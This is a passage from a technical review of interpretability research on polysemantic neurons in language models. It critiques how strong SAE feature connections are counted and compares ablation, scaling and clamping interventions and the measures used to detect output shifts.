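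The result also depends on how we combine the strengths within a cluster. If we take the average instead of the maximum, the strength of dogs on C falls to 0.155 and that of poetry on A to 0.185. Neither connection counts as strong any more, which leaves A with two clusters and C with one.

### What a strong connection is

Gong and colleagues define a feature's direction as its decoder column, rescaled to length 1, so "connection strength" most naturally means an entry of this direction. They also use the term "alignment values", which supports this reading because Neuronpedia's "Neuron Alignment" table lists the neurons on which a feature has the largest weights. For one feature of GPT-2 small, the table gives +0.24 for neuron 462 and +0.16 for neuron 724.

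The SAE on that page takes as input the residual stream just before layer 6, so "neuron 462" is a coordinate of the stream and not a hidden unit of a feed-forward block. Gong and colleagues used different SAEs, but theirs seem to be similar in this respect. They describe the SAE's input as a vector with the width of the model's token embeddings, which is 512 for Pythia-70M and 768 for GPT-2 small, whereas the feed-forward blocks have 2,048 and 3,072 hidden units. The neurons in this study are therefore probably coordinates of the residual stream, or of the vectors that attention and feed-forward blocks add to it. All of a feed-forward block's hidden units contribute to each coordinate of its output, so a strong connection to one coordinate doesn't single out any hidden unit.

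If strengths are entries of a direction with length 1, a feature can have only a limited number of strong connections, because the squares of the entries add up to 1. An entry above 0.2 contributes more than 0.04 to this sum, and 25 such entries would contribute more than 1, so at most 24 entries can exceed 0.2. A feature that spreads evenly over 100 neurons has a strength of 0.1 on each and no strong connections.

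The limit depends on the direction's length. For a direction of length L, fewer than 25L² entries can be above 0.2, so a length of 1.5 allows up to 56. The Neuronpedia page suggests that lengths other than 1 can occur. Next to each value, it gives the value's share of the direction's L₁ norm (the sum of its entries' absolute values), which is 0.8% for neuron 462 and 0.5% for neuron 724. Allowing for rounding, the norm must be at least 28.2. A direction of length 1 with 768 entries can't have an L₁ norm above √768, or about 27.7, so either this direction is slightly longer than 1 or the site doesn't round in the usual way. The example in *sae dashboard*, the documentation of a tool for building such pages, first rescales the directions to length 1. If Gong and colleagues took their strengths from a table built without that step, a threshold of 0.2 would be stricter for some features than for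 others.

A "strong" connection in this sense can be a small part of a feature. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, neuron A had a strength of ½ for dice, and removing its contribution weakened the readout for dice by ½², or a quarter. At a strength of 0.2, the readout would weaken by only 0.2², or 4%. Two features that each have a strength of 0.2 on the same neuron also needn't overlap much, since the shared neuron adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine similarity of their directions.

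The count also depends on whether the threshold applies to signed or absolute values. In the same example, cats had a strength of −1 on neuron A, so A has two strong connections, to dice and poetry, if the values are signed, and three if they are absolute. A neuron whose activation falls sharply whenever cats appear is arguably connected to cats, and counting only positive values would omit that connection.

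### The distribution of counts

On average, fewer than 5% of the neurons in each layer are polysemantic by this measure. That is about 25 of 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, or 38 of 768 in GPT-2 small. Among neurons with at least one strong connection, more than a third are connected to only one or two clusters. Others are connected to dozens, and a few to more than 500. Gong and colleagues call the neurons with more than 500 connections "super-neurons".

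The count finds only neurons on which many features are concentrated, which is a narrower property than having several functions. The 5% is therefore compatible with the earlier evidence that polysemantic neurons are common, since the other 95% don't necessarily have a single function. Many of them may have no strong connection to any feature, because the features that involve them are spread over too many neurons for any entry to reach 0.2. If superposition is the main source of polysemanticity, features will often be spread out in this way, and the count will miss them.

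To check whether the high counts could arise by chance, suppose the feature directions were unrelated to the coordinates. An entry of a random direction in 512 dimensions has a typical size of 0.044, and about five in a million exceed 0.2 in absolute value. With 32,768 features, a neuron in Pythia-70M would have 0.16 strong connections on average. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, we would expect fewer than one strong connection in the entire SAE. Neurons with hundreds of clusters are far outside this range, so if the strengths are what they seem to be, some coordinates play a special role.

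This result is in tension with *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which reports that independently trained transformers compute the same function in residual-stream coordinates that differ by a random rotation. Pythia-70M is one of the models listed in its title. If nothing tied features to particular coordinates, super-neurons in the residual stream would be very unlikely. The rotation may be only approximately random and leave out a few special coordinates, or the super-neurons may be mostly in other parts of the model.

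But even a special coordinate need not have 500 functions. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take much larger values than the rest. SAE training penalizes squared errors, which strongly favors reconstructing these coordinates accurately, and the SAE may do so by giving them weight in many decoder directions. Such a coordinate would have hundreds of strong connections because of its scale. The count doesn't show whether super-neurons are coordinates of this kind. It would help to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training the SAE and see whether the same neurons still stand out.

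### Choices that change the count

According to the paper's main text, Gong and colleagues cluster features by their descriptions, but according to the appendix, they cluster them by the meaning of the texts that activate them. The two methods often give the same clusters, since the descriptions summarize the texts. But suppose one feature is active on the word "dice" and another on the word "rules", both in reviews of board games. The texts are similar but the descriptions are not, so the features would form two clusters by the first method and one by the second.

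The main text and the appendix also differ on what is counted. In the main text, a neuron's count includes every cluster connected to it with a strength of at least 0.2. The appendix adds the restriction that each cluster counts only for its three best-aligned neurons, which can only lower the counts. In the invented example, dice had strengths of 0.27 on neuron A and 0.30 on neuron C. If two other neurons had strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 for dice, A would rank fourth and dice would not count toward its total, even though 0.27 is well above the threshold.

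Gong and colleagues justify the restriction by the SAEs' "sparsity setting of 3". This is hard to follow, because an SAE's sparsity limits how many features are active on one input, whereas the restriction concerns how many neurons one feature is strongly connected to. A feature that is active on very few inputs can still have a direction that involves every neuron in the layer. The appendix also refers to checking connections "at the cluster level" without giving a formula for combining the strengths of a cluster's features. As the invented example showed, the choice of formula alone can determine whether a neuron counts as polysemantic.

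The counts also depend on the similarity threshold for merging features. For an SAE on Pythia-70M's residual stream, Gong and colleagues report that 89.6% of feature pairs have descriptions with a similarity below 0.4, and 67.4% below 0.3. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 would therefore raise the share of pairs similar enough to merge from about one in ten to about one in three, which could greatly reduce the counts.

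The number of clusters also depends on how the algorithm measures the similarity between two groups. It can compare only their two closest members, in which case poodles may merge with wolves, wolves with forests and forests with timber prices, until a single cluster contains most of the features. Or it can require every pair in a cluster to pass the threshold, which produces more and smaller clusters. With one feature pair in ten above 0.4, these two rules could give very different counts. The boundary of 500 for super-neurons is therefore meaningful only under a particular set of choices, though the ranking of neurons might stay the same under others.

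### Unstable features

Another problem is that the features may differ between SAEs, even when the SAEs are trained on the same data. Gong and colleagues list this as the first limitation of their study, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), and note that the features also vary with dictionary size and training settings. A neuron's count may therefore partly depend on which SAE was used.

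Merging features makes the count less dependent on the choice of SAE. Suppose one SAE splits dogs into poodles and terriers, and another splits them into puppies and working dogs. Both sets should merge into a cluster about dogs, so a neuron connected to dogs keeps its count. Merging doesn't help if the second SAE has no feature for dice, or if it combines dice with another topic in a single direction. We could measure how much the choice of SAE matters by training several SAEs on the same activations, repeating the procedure for each, and checking whether the same neurons get high counts. A correlation close to 1 between the counts would suggest that the choice matters fairly little.

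Gong and colleagues have some evidence that their results don't depend on a single SAE. They looked for tokens that strongly activate features whose descriptions are unrelated to places but whose directions overlap with those of location features. They found 1,309 such tokens in Pythia-70M and 932 in GPT-2 small, with 193 appearing in both sets. Two random draws of these sizes from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share about 24. This suggests that SAEs trained on two different models recover some of the same overlaps between features, though part of the agreement could come from common tokens that activate many features in any model. The comparison also concerns pairs of features, so it doesn't directly support the counts for individual neurons.

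Gong and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The neurons in a transformer with random weights have no learned functions, but an SAE can still find features in it that seem interpretable. This can happen because even a random network gives different vectors to different tokens, and an SAE could pick out the vectors that come from "dice". Given a series of texts containing that word, GPT-4o-mini would then write a sensible description.

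I expect this to affect the clusters' labels more than the existence of strong connections. In a random network, feature directions should bear little relation to the coordinates, and by the calculation above almost no neuron would have a strong connection, so high counts in a trained model would still need an explanation. But a cluster with a clear label may reflect a regularity in the text that the trained model doesn't use. Running the full procedure on Pythia-70M with random weights would test both points.

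### A second describing model

To check whether their results depended on GPT-4o-mini, Gong and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, write new descriptions for the features of one SAE, on an attention layer of Pythia-70M. DeepSeek-V3 received the texts that activated each feature most, with the activating tokens marked, and had to summarize them in at most 32 words. The two sets of descriptions gave closely aligned similarities between features. Gong and colleagues then repeated some of their experiments on feature directions with the new descriptions and found the same pattern.

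So the clusters probably don't depend much on which language model writes the descriptions, at least in this layer. But both models described the same features using the same kind of evidence, so their agreement doesn't show whether another SAE would have produced different features. Both models would also write sensible descriptions for the features of a transformer with random weights. And the check compares similarities and the effects of feature directions, not the number of clusters per neuron.

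Two describing models can also make the same mistake, because both are given the texts on which a feature is active but not the feature's effect on the output of the model being studied. For example, a feature that is active in medical statistics may mainly raise the probability of the word "among". The description "statistics in health research" would put it in a cluster with other features about medicine, although it functions more like a feature for prepositions. Some descriptions are also too vague to identify any function. One feature in the study is described as "references to the world and its various aspects".

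Finally, features with dissimilar descriptions may still be related. In the extended version, Gong and colleagues selected pairs of features whose descriptions had a similarity below 0.4 but whose directions overlapped strongly, and asked two language models whether the features in each pair were related. DeepSeek-V3 found a relation in 9.5% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 26.8%. They gave the same answer for 81% of pairs, but most of this agreement would be expected by chance because both usually answered "unrelated". (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41 for pairs from Pythia-70M and 0.22 for pairs from GPT-2 small.) The two models agreed that more than 70% of the pairs were unrelated, which supports counting the features in most pairs as separate.

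One exception is a pair made up of a feature for playing cards and a feature for authors of economic studies. According to GPT-5-mini, they are connected by the string "card", which is also an economist's surname. Clustering by description puts the two features in separate clusters, so a neuron strongly connected to both would count as polysemantic. On Ait Hou and Hwa's account of shared word forms, however, the neuron may detect a single word.

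## How an activation is suppressed or amplified

Input clusters and connected features suggest functions that a neuron might have. To find out which of these affect the output, researchers change the neuron's activation while the model is running. The model computes everything up to the neuron as usual. Added code then replaces the activation a with another number, which the later layers use instead. The model's weights stay the same, so removing the code restores the original behaviour.

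### Scaling moves the stream along one line

The simplest operation multiplies a by a scale factor s. The neuron then adds s·a·v to the residual stream instead of a·v, where v is its output weights, so the stream changes by

s·a·v − a·v = (s − 1)·a·v

Because v is fixed, the scale factor and the input can change only the length of the push and whether it points along v or in the opposite direction.

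To get a score for each possible next token, the model takes the inner product of the final stream with a vector that belongs to the token. If we ignore normalisation and the layers in between, a token's score changes by (s − 1)·a times the projection of v on that vector. Suppose a = 2, and v projects 0.3 on token A and 0.2 on token B:

- s = 3 adds 2 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 to A's score and 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 to B's.
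- s = 0 removes 0.6 from A's score and 0.4 from B's.

On another text, where a is 0.5, s = 3 adds 0.3 and 0.2 to the two scores. The ratio between the changes is always three to two. If A is a word about dice and B a word about poetry, no choice of s raises one score without raising the other, even if the text is entirely about dice. If v had a negative projection on B, the scores would move in opposite directions, also in a fixed ratio.

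A token whose score rises can still become less likely, because the model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If A and B start at 50% each, s = 3 moves A to about 60% and B to about 40%. If they start at 1% each and other tokens share the rest, they rise to about 3.2% and 2.1%. Recording only the most likely token, or only the probability of B, could therefore hide the rise in both scores.

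The neuron also affects the output through later layers. The total change in any score is (s − 1)·a times the rate at which that score changes as the stream moves along v, provided the push is small enough for the rate to stay constant. On a single text, the changes in the scores therefore keep the same ratio as s varies. But the rates depend on the rest of the stream, so this ratio can vary from text to text, unlike in the direct contribution.

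The same formula applies when a study uses "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream, as Gong and colleagues probably do. Multiplying coordinate i by s adds (s − 1) times its current value along that coordinate's axis. In this case, the intervention also scales everything that the token's initial vector and all earlier layers have added to the coordinate.

### Replacing the activation with another value

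Other operations discard a and put a different number in its place. They all move the stream along v too, and they differ only in how far:

| Operation | New activation | Multiple of v added to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | s·a | (s − 1)·a |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −a |
| Mean ablation | m, the average over a dataset | m − a |
| Peak ablation | p, the most frequent value | p − a |
| Resample ablation | a′, from a randomly chosen input | a′ − a |
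| Counterfactual ablation | a′, from a matched input | a′ − a |
| Optimal ablation | c, the constant that does least damage | c − a |
| Clamping | k, a fixed high value | k − a |

Zero ablation shows what the model does if the neuron adds nothing, so it is the right test for someone who plans to delete the neuron. It can mislead as a measure of how much the neuron contributes on a particular text because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts it, zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the other 10%. The later layers have been trained with at least 1·v in the stream on every token. Zero ablation removes this constant amount even on tokens where the activation is only 1, and the resulting damage can make the neuron look important everywhere.

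Mean ablation avoids part of this problem. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, divides a head's output into its average and the deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The neuron in the example has an average activation of 1.4, so on ordinary tokens mean ablation adds 0.4·v, a smaller disturbance than the −1·v of zero ablation.

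How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to the units most involved in grammatical judgments. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, and the average activations were almost exactly zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often clearly different from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Much of the research on polysemantic neurons uses GPT-2, so the choice of method may change the results of these studies.

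Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never normally takes. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half of all tokens and 4 on the rest, its average is 2. The average also depends on the dataset. If a researcher computes it only on texts about dice, and the activation is always near 2 on these texts, mean ablation leaves it almost unchanged and the neuron seems irrelevant to dice. To avoid this, the dataset has to include texts on which the neuron is inactive.

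*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, uses zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results. This is a weak reason, since consistent results can still be wrong.

Peak ablation assumes that a neuron has a resting value and departs from it when the input contains something relevant. The method replaces the neuron's activation with this value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, estimate the value by sorting the neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the example above, the resting value is 1, so peak ablation changes nothing on ordinary tokens and removes 4·v on the others.

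They tested the method by ablating randomly chosen neurons in attention layers. With half of these neurons ablated, the language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 51.3% of the time under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, compared with 60.1% for the intact model. Replacing activations with values from random inputs lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%. Peak ablation did not have an advantage in every model. In an image classifier, the three constant values gave about the same results, and in RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, zero ablation did better than peak ablation once 90% of the neurons were ablated (11.2% against 6.4%).

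Pochinkov and colleagues avoided feed-forward neurons because the activation function treats positive and negative values differently, which makes the distributions harder to analyse. For a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most tokens, the most frequent value is zero, so peak ablation and zero ablation are the same. A neuron with two peaks has no single resting value, so peak ablation uses the taller peak.

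### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. The new value is always one the neuron actually takes, but it may be badly wrong for the current text. Counterfactual ablation instead uses an input that matches the original in everything except the property under study. It measures how much the neuron contributes to the difference in the model's output between the two inputs.

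Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compare three of these methods on feed-forward neurons. For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to the difference, which is about 1,770 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, and ablated them while the model worked on other tasks of the same kind. Accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

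| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values are the most harmful because they push the model toward the wrong answer, whereas the other values only remove information. Their selection method probably also widens the gap. They ranked neurons by the estimated effect of setting each to its counterfactual value, which favours neurons for which this replacement matters. Neither zero nor mean ablation was consistently more harmful than the other.

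Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input can be misleading when the neuron is polysemantic. If the activation is 2 on a text about dice and also 2 on a text about poetry, swapping the two values has no effect. A researcher could conclude that the neuron plays no part in either topic, although removing its contribution would affect both. The replacement has to come from an input that activates none of the neuron's functions, and choosing one requires a fairly complete list of those functions.

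### Fitted constants and clamping

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt performance. In deletion, the model loses information about the input. In "spoofing", the new value carries false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or unlike any input in its training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component contributed. To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

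Replacing an activation with the best constant does no more damage on average than any other replacement that is independent of the input. This includes random replacements, because their average damage is an average over the constants they might take, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of those constants. There is no formula for the best constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate data stops improving.

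Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If optimal ablation avoids spoofing, most of the damage from zero ablation on this task came from spoofing. But the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the figures for single neurons could be quite different.

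A fitted constant can also hide a neuron's contribution. If a neuron has almost the same activation on every text about dice, replacing that activation with a constant fitted to these texts does no damage. Optimal ablation then correctly shows that the neuron doesn't distinguish between texts about dice, but the model might still handle dice worse without the neuron's contribution.

Clamping sets the activation to the same high value k on every token. It tests whether the neuron can produce a behaviour that the input would not normally prompt. Scaling can't test this if the neuron is inactive, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Scaling changes the activation most where the neuron is already most active, while clamping changes it most where the activation is lowest, so the two methods can give different results for the same neuron. If an effect appears only under clamping, the neuron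 can cause it but may not do so in ordinary text.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, a study of neurons associated with false answers, multiply activations by factors from 0 to 3 and derive how a neuron's share of its layer's output responds. Let y be the output of the feed-forward block. The neuron's share is the length of a·v divided by the length of y. After scaling, it becomes

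share(s) = s·‖a·v‖ / ‖y + (s − 1)·a·v‖

In a block with thousands of neurons, a·v is usually tiny compared with y, so multiplying the activation by s barely changes the length of y and multiplies the neuron's share by about s. For example, if the share is 1%, tripling the activation changes the length of y by at most 2%, and the new share is between 2.9% and 3.1%. The approximation is poor when the neuron's share is large. If the share is 30% and v points in the same direction as y, tripling the activation raises the share to 56%, while the approximation gives 90%.

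Gao and colleagues conclude that the scale factor has a linear relationship with the neuron's "functional importance". Their derivation shows linearity only up to the output of the feed-forward block, not in the model's scores or behaviour. In their experiments, some models became less compliant at intermediate scale factors before becoming more compliant again.

One reason is normalisation. The model typically rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it and before computing its scores, so a larger contribution from one neuron shrinks all the others. Gemma 2 also rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream. Suppose a neuron's contribution has length 1, and the rest of the block's output has length 10 and lies at right angles to it. After rescaling, s = 3 multiplies the neuron's contribution by 2.9, which is close to linear, but s = 15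 multiplies it by only 8.4 and shrinks the rest to 56%. A behaviour may therefore weaken at s = 15 simply because it depends on the other neurons.

The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* compares linear estimates with measured effects in Gemma-2-2B. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model favours "Austin" over "Sacramento" by 6.15 points of score. If the prompt mentions San Francisco instead of Dallas, it favours "Sacramento". The experiment used the second prompt as a source of activations for the first:

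1. For each neuron, compute δ, its activation on the San Francisco prompt minus its activation on the Dallas prompt.
2. Compute g, the rate at which Sacramento's lead over Austin changes with the neuron's activation.
3. Take δ·g as the estimated effect of copying the neuron's activation from one prompt to the other.
4. Copy the activations of the neurons with the largest positive estimates, and measure the actual effect.

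For neurons in layer 19, at several tokens, the estimates added up to 7.70 points. The measured change was 5.71, so the estimate was about 35% too high. Sacramento's probability rose from 0.07% to 15.4%, which still left it slightly behind Austin. One neuron accounted for 70% to 80% of the estimated effect. (The post's summary attributes the whole change to this neuron, but the detailed account describes a group.)

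A second experiment varied the size of the change by adding α·δ to each activation, so that α = 1 copies the other prompt's value exactly. The best effect grew as α went from 0.25 to 1, then levelled off or declined slightly. The linear estimates were accurate for small groups of neurons and too high for large ones. The post suggests normalisation and counteracting changes in later layers as causes but doesn't test them separately. The evidence comes from one model and a few prompts. The linear estimate seems good enough for choosing which neurons to test, but it can't replace measuring the effect of changing them.

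Linear estimates can also be too low. For example, a later ReLU neuron may be inactive on the original text because its weighted sum is −1. If the dot product of v with its input weights is 0.2 and a = 2, scaling adds 0.4·(s − 1) to the sum, so the later neuron becomes active only when s exceeds 3.5. The gradient at s = 1 is zero, so a linear estimate predicts no effect at any scale. An experiment that stops at s = 3 would seem to confirm that prediction.

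### Negative activations

In gated feed-forward blocks, activations can be negative, which makes "more active" ambiguous. The forum post gives the example of a neuron with an activation of −3.25 on the word "is". If v has a negative projection on "Austin", the product of the activation and this projection is positive, so the neuron raises the score of "Austin". Multiplying the activation by 3 gives −9.75 and strengthens this effect, but clamping it to +5 reverses the effect. Both operations might appear in a paper as amplification.

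In the same post, adding between 0.25 and 2 to this neuron's activation slightly increased Austin's lead over the word "the", while large changes in either direction reduced it. If the effect were linear, changes in opposite directions would have opposite effects. The neuron's apparent role also depended on which word "Austin" was compared with. Ablating the neuron reduced Austin's lead over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 points, suggesting that it supports "Austin", but increased Austin's lead over "Sacramento", suggesting that it opposes "Austin".

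### Activations outside the normal range

Multiplying an activation by a large factor can put the model in states that never arise in ordinary use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. They also prove that swapping values one neuron at a time can create unnatural states even if every value is ordinary. Suppose that the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which are both possible points, gives (1, 1). This is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

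Grant and colleagues argue that putting a model in an unnatural state is sometimes harmless, for instance if later layers are insensitive to the direction of the change. It is a problem if the state activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use, which may even produce the behaviour that the researcher expected. For example, suppose that multiplying a neuron's activation by s = 15 in a text about dice produces words about poetry. The neuron may contribute to poetry in ordinary text, or the multiplication may have activated later neurons that no ordinary text activates. A gradual increase in poetry words starting just above s = 1 would favour the first explanation.

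*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for unnatural states automatically. For a single neuron, this amounts to flagging any new activation that is more than 2 standard deviations from the average. It then classifies a flagged change as harmful if the change has at least a tenth of the effect that the experiment is meant to explain.

Both steps are crude. Many neurons are near zero on most tokens and occasionally very active, so their strongest natural activations can be far more than 2 standard deviations from the average. A large effect also doesn't prove that the model used an abnormal pathway. Checking neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations like (1, 1). Checking them jointly would catch some of these, but the threshold would have to rise with the number of neurons, because an ordinary point in hundreds of dimensions is much more than 2 standard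 deviations from the centre.

### Which tokens to change

A neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a researcher also has to decide at which tokens to change it. Changing the activation only at the last token of the prompt affects the prediction of the next token without going through attention to earlier tokens, which makes the result easier to trace. In the first forum experiment, the last token accounted for 88% of the effect.

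Changing a neuron's activation only at the last token can miss effects it has earlier in the text. For example, the neuron may help the model recognise "dice" at the word itself, and attention may then move that information to the end of the prompt. An intervention at the last token comes too late to affect this. Changing the activation at every token captures the earlier effect, but it also means intervening in many more places. When the model writes a long answer, each altered word also becomes part of the input for the next, so a small initial effect can grow into a completely different text. This makes it hard to tell what the neuron did directly. Giving the altered model a fixed text and measuring its predictions at each position limits this problem.

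### One neuron or a group

Scaling one neuron is the cleanest test of that neuron's functions, but the effect may be too small to detect. Scaling a group adds up the pushes:

(s − 1)·(a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + a₃·v₃ + …)

When several neurons are scaled together, the input affects the direction of the combined change as well as its size, because the neurons' relative activations differ from text to text. Suppose the first neuron's output vector, v₁, promotes words about dice, and the second's, v₂, promotes words about poetry. If the first neuron is active only on dice and the second only on poetry, amplifying both strengthens whichever topic is present. The same result from a single neuron would need another explanation, since the direction of its direct effect is fixed. Evidence about a group therefore doesn't show that any neuron in it is polysemantic.

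Ablating larger groups of neurons also has less specific effects. Han and colleagues repeated the counterfactual ablation with groups of different sizes. Ablating the top 0.05% of neurons reduced accuracy by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 1.2 points on tasks of other kinds. Ablating the top 5% reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio between the two drops fell from about 13 to less than 3.

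### Controls

Any sufficiently large disturbance can change a model's output, so researchers need to compare the effect of changing the chosen neurons with the effect of changing others. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%. The loss from random units was nearly three quarters as large, so the selected units' role in grammar is unlikely to explain all of the 7.88% loss.

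Random neurons are a fair comparison only if they are disturbed by a similar amount. Researchers usually choose neurons because they are unusually active or have many strong connections, whereas a random neuron may be almost inactive on the same text. Multiplying an activation of 0.01 by 3 does very little, whatever the neuron's function. A matched control should come from the same layer and have a similar |a|·‖v‖, so that the same s produces a push of similar length. For a group, the number of neurons and the length of the combined push should also match, because pushes in similar directions add up to a longer push than those in unrelated directions.

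In the forum post's other controls, reversing the sign of every activation difference reversed the sign of the effect in all 12 runs. Using random neurons, or shuffling the differences among the chosen neurons, brought the effect close to zero. Changing activations at the wrong token, or copying them from an unrelated prompt, weakened it. Together, these results make it unlikely that a general disturbance caused the shift from Austin to Sacramento.

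For a polysemantic neuron, the comparison must also include outputs unrelated to any of its suspected functions. If amplifying the neuron makes words about dice and poetry more likely, but does the same for words about cooking and law, it may only be making the model's predictions less certain. If amplifying matched neurons changes the probabilities of dice and poetry words just as much, the result is not evidence that the neuron under study is connected to either topic.

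## Whether outputs move toward the connected clusters

Suppose a neuron is strongly connected to two feature clusters, one about dice and one about poetry. If the model's outputs follow these clusters, amplifying the neuron should make words about dice or poetry more likely, and suppressing it should make them less likely. Gong and colleagues looked for such shifts after counting the clusters connected to each neuron. To detect them, they needed to measure how close a model's predictions are to a cluster.

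### Two measures of closeness

The measurements use a set of tokens to represent each feature. In the extended version of the paper, this set contains every token on which the feature's activation exceeds 80% of its maximum. If the activation peaks at 10 on "dice" and reaches 9 on "die" and 5 on "cards", the set contains only "dice" and "die". The first version started with the token that activated the feature most strongly and added the tokens with the most similar embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

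Let O be the model's predictions, p(t) the probability it gives to t as the next token, and T the feature's token set. The similarity s(t, T) is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of t and the embedding of any token in T. The weighted cosine similarity is then

c(O, T) = sum of p(t) · s(t, T) over the predicted tokens t

and its relative change after an intervention is

Δc = (c after − c before) / c before

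The weighted overlap is stricter, because it counts only predicted tokens that belong to the set:

w(O, T) = sum of p(t) over the predicted tokens t that are in T

In the first version, the sums cover only the ten most likely next tokens.

The two measures can disagree. Take a vocabulary of four words and a feature whose token set contains only "dice". The embeddings of "dice" and "cards" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and all other pairs have 0.1. An intervention changes the probabilities like this:

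| Word | Similarity to the set | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| dice | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cards | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| sonnet | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| rain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The weighted cosine similarity rises 42%, from 0.2 + 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.38 to 0.1 + 0.42 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.54. The weighted overlap falls 50%, from 0.2 to 0.1. The output moved toward dice by the first measure and away from dice by the second.

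Whether overlap or cosine similarity is the better measure depends on what we take the neuron's function to be. If the function is games of chance, overlap is too strict because it counts a shift from "dice" to "cards" as a failure. Cosine similarity is too lenient when the function is the word "dice", since "cards" can still score well. Embeddings also reflect spelling and usage, so a token can score well without being close in meaning to any token in the set.

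The first version also reported two rank correlations, which compare how the predictions and the set order the tokens they share. It gave absolute values, so a reversed order scored the same as an identical one. With only two shared tokens, the absolute value is always 1. The extended version relies on the cosine measure and the overlap, which at least distinguish movement toward a set from movement away from it.

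Both measures depend on how confident the model is, which matters when the scale factor is large. Suppose the ten most likely tokens together have a probability of 40%, and their average similarity to some set is 0.3, which gives c = 0.12. If an intervention raises the top ten's combined probability to 80%, c doubles to 0.24 even if the average similarity stays the same. This happens for every set whose average similarity is unchanged, whether or not the set is related to the neuron. An intervention that merely concentrates the predictions can therefore look like movement toward a cluster. Multiplying an activation by 20 could well do this, since a large change in a single direction favours whichever tokens it raises most. Rescaling the ten probabilities to add up to 1 would prevent the problem.

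The tokens a feature responds to can also differ from the tokens it promotes. The token set contains tokens on which the feature is active when the model reads them, while the measures look at the tokens the model predicts next. For example, a feature that is active on "San" may mainly raise the probability of "Francisco". If amplifying a connected neuron has this effect, the model is using the feature normally, but its predictions move toward the feature's token set only if the embeddings of "Francisco" and "San" are close. The measures can therefore miss real effects as well as register spurious ones.

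### The neuron experiment

Gong and colleagues ran the neuron experiment on Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They needed texts that a given token could plausibly continue, so they had DeepSeek-V3 write three unfinished sentences for each token in the vocabulary, or about 150,000 sentences per model. For "apple", one sentence is "She reached into the bag and pulled out". They instructed DeepSeek-V3 to vary the contexts and to write sentences that grammatically require the target token next.

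The researchers grouped the strongly connected neurons by how many clusters each was connected to, which ranged from one to more than 500 for super-neurons. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by scale factors between 0 and 20 and measured how far the predictions shifted relative to the neuron's connected clusters.

They report two findings:

- Neurons with more connected clusters affect the output more.
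- Super-neurons are an exception when masked (s = 0). Masking them has even less effect than masking neurons with few clusters, while amplifying them has a very large effect.

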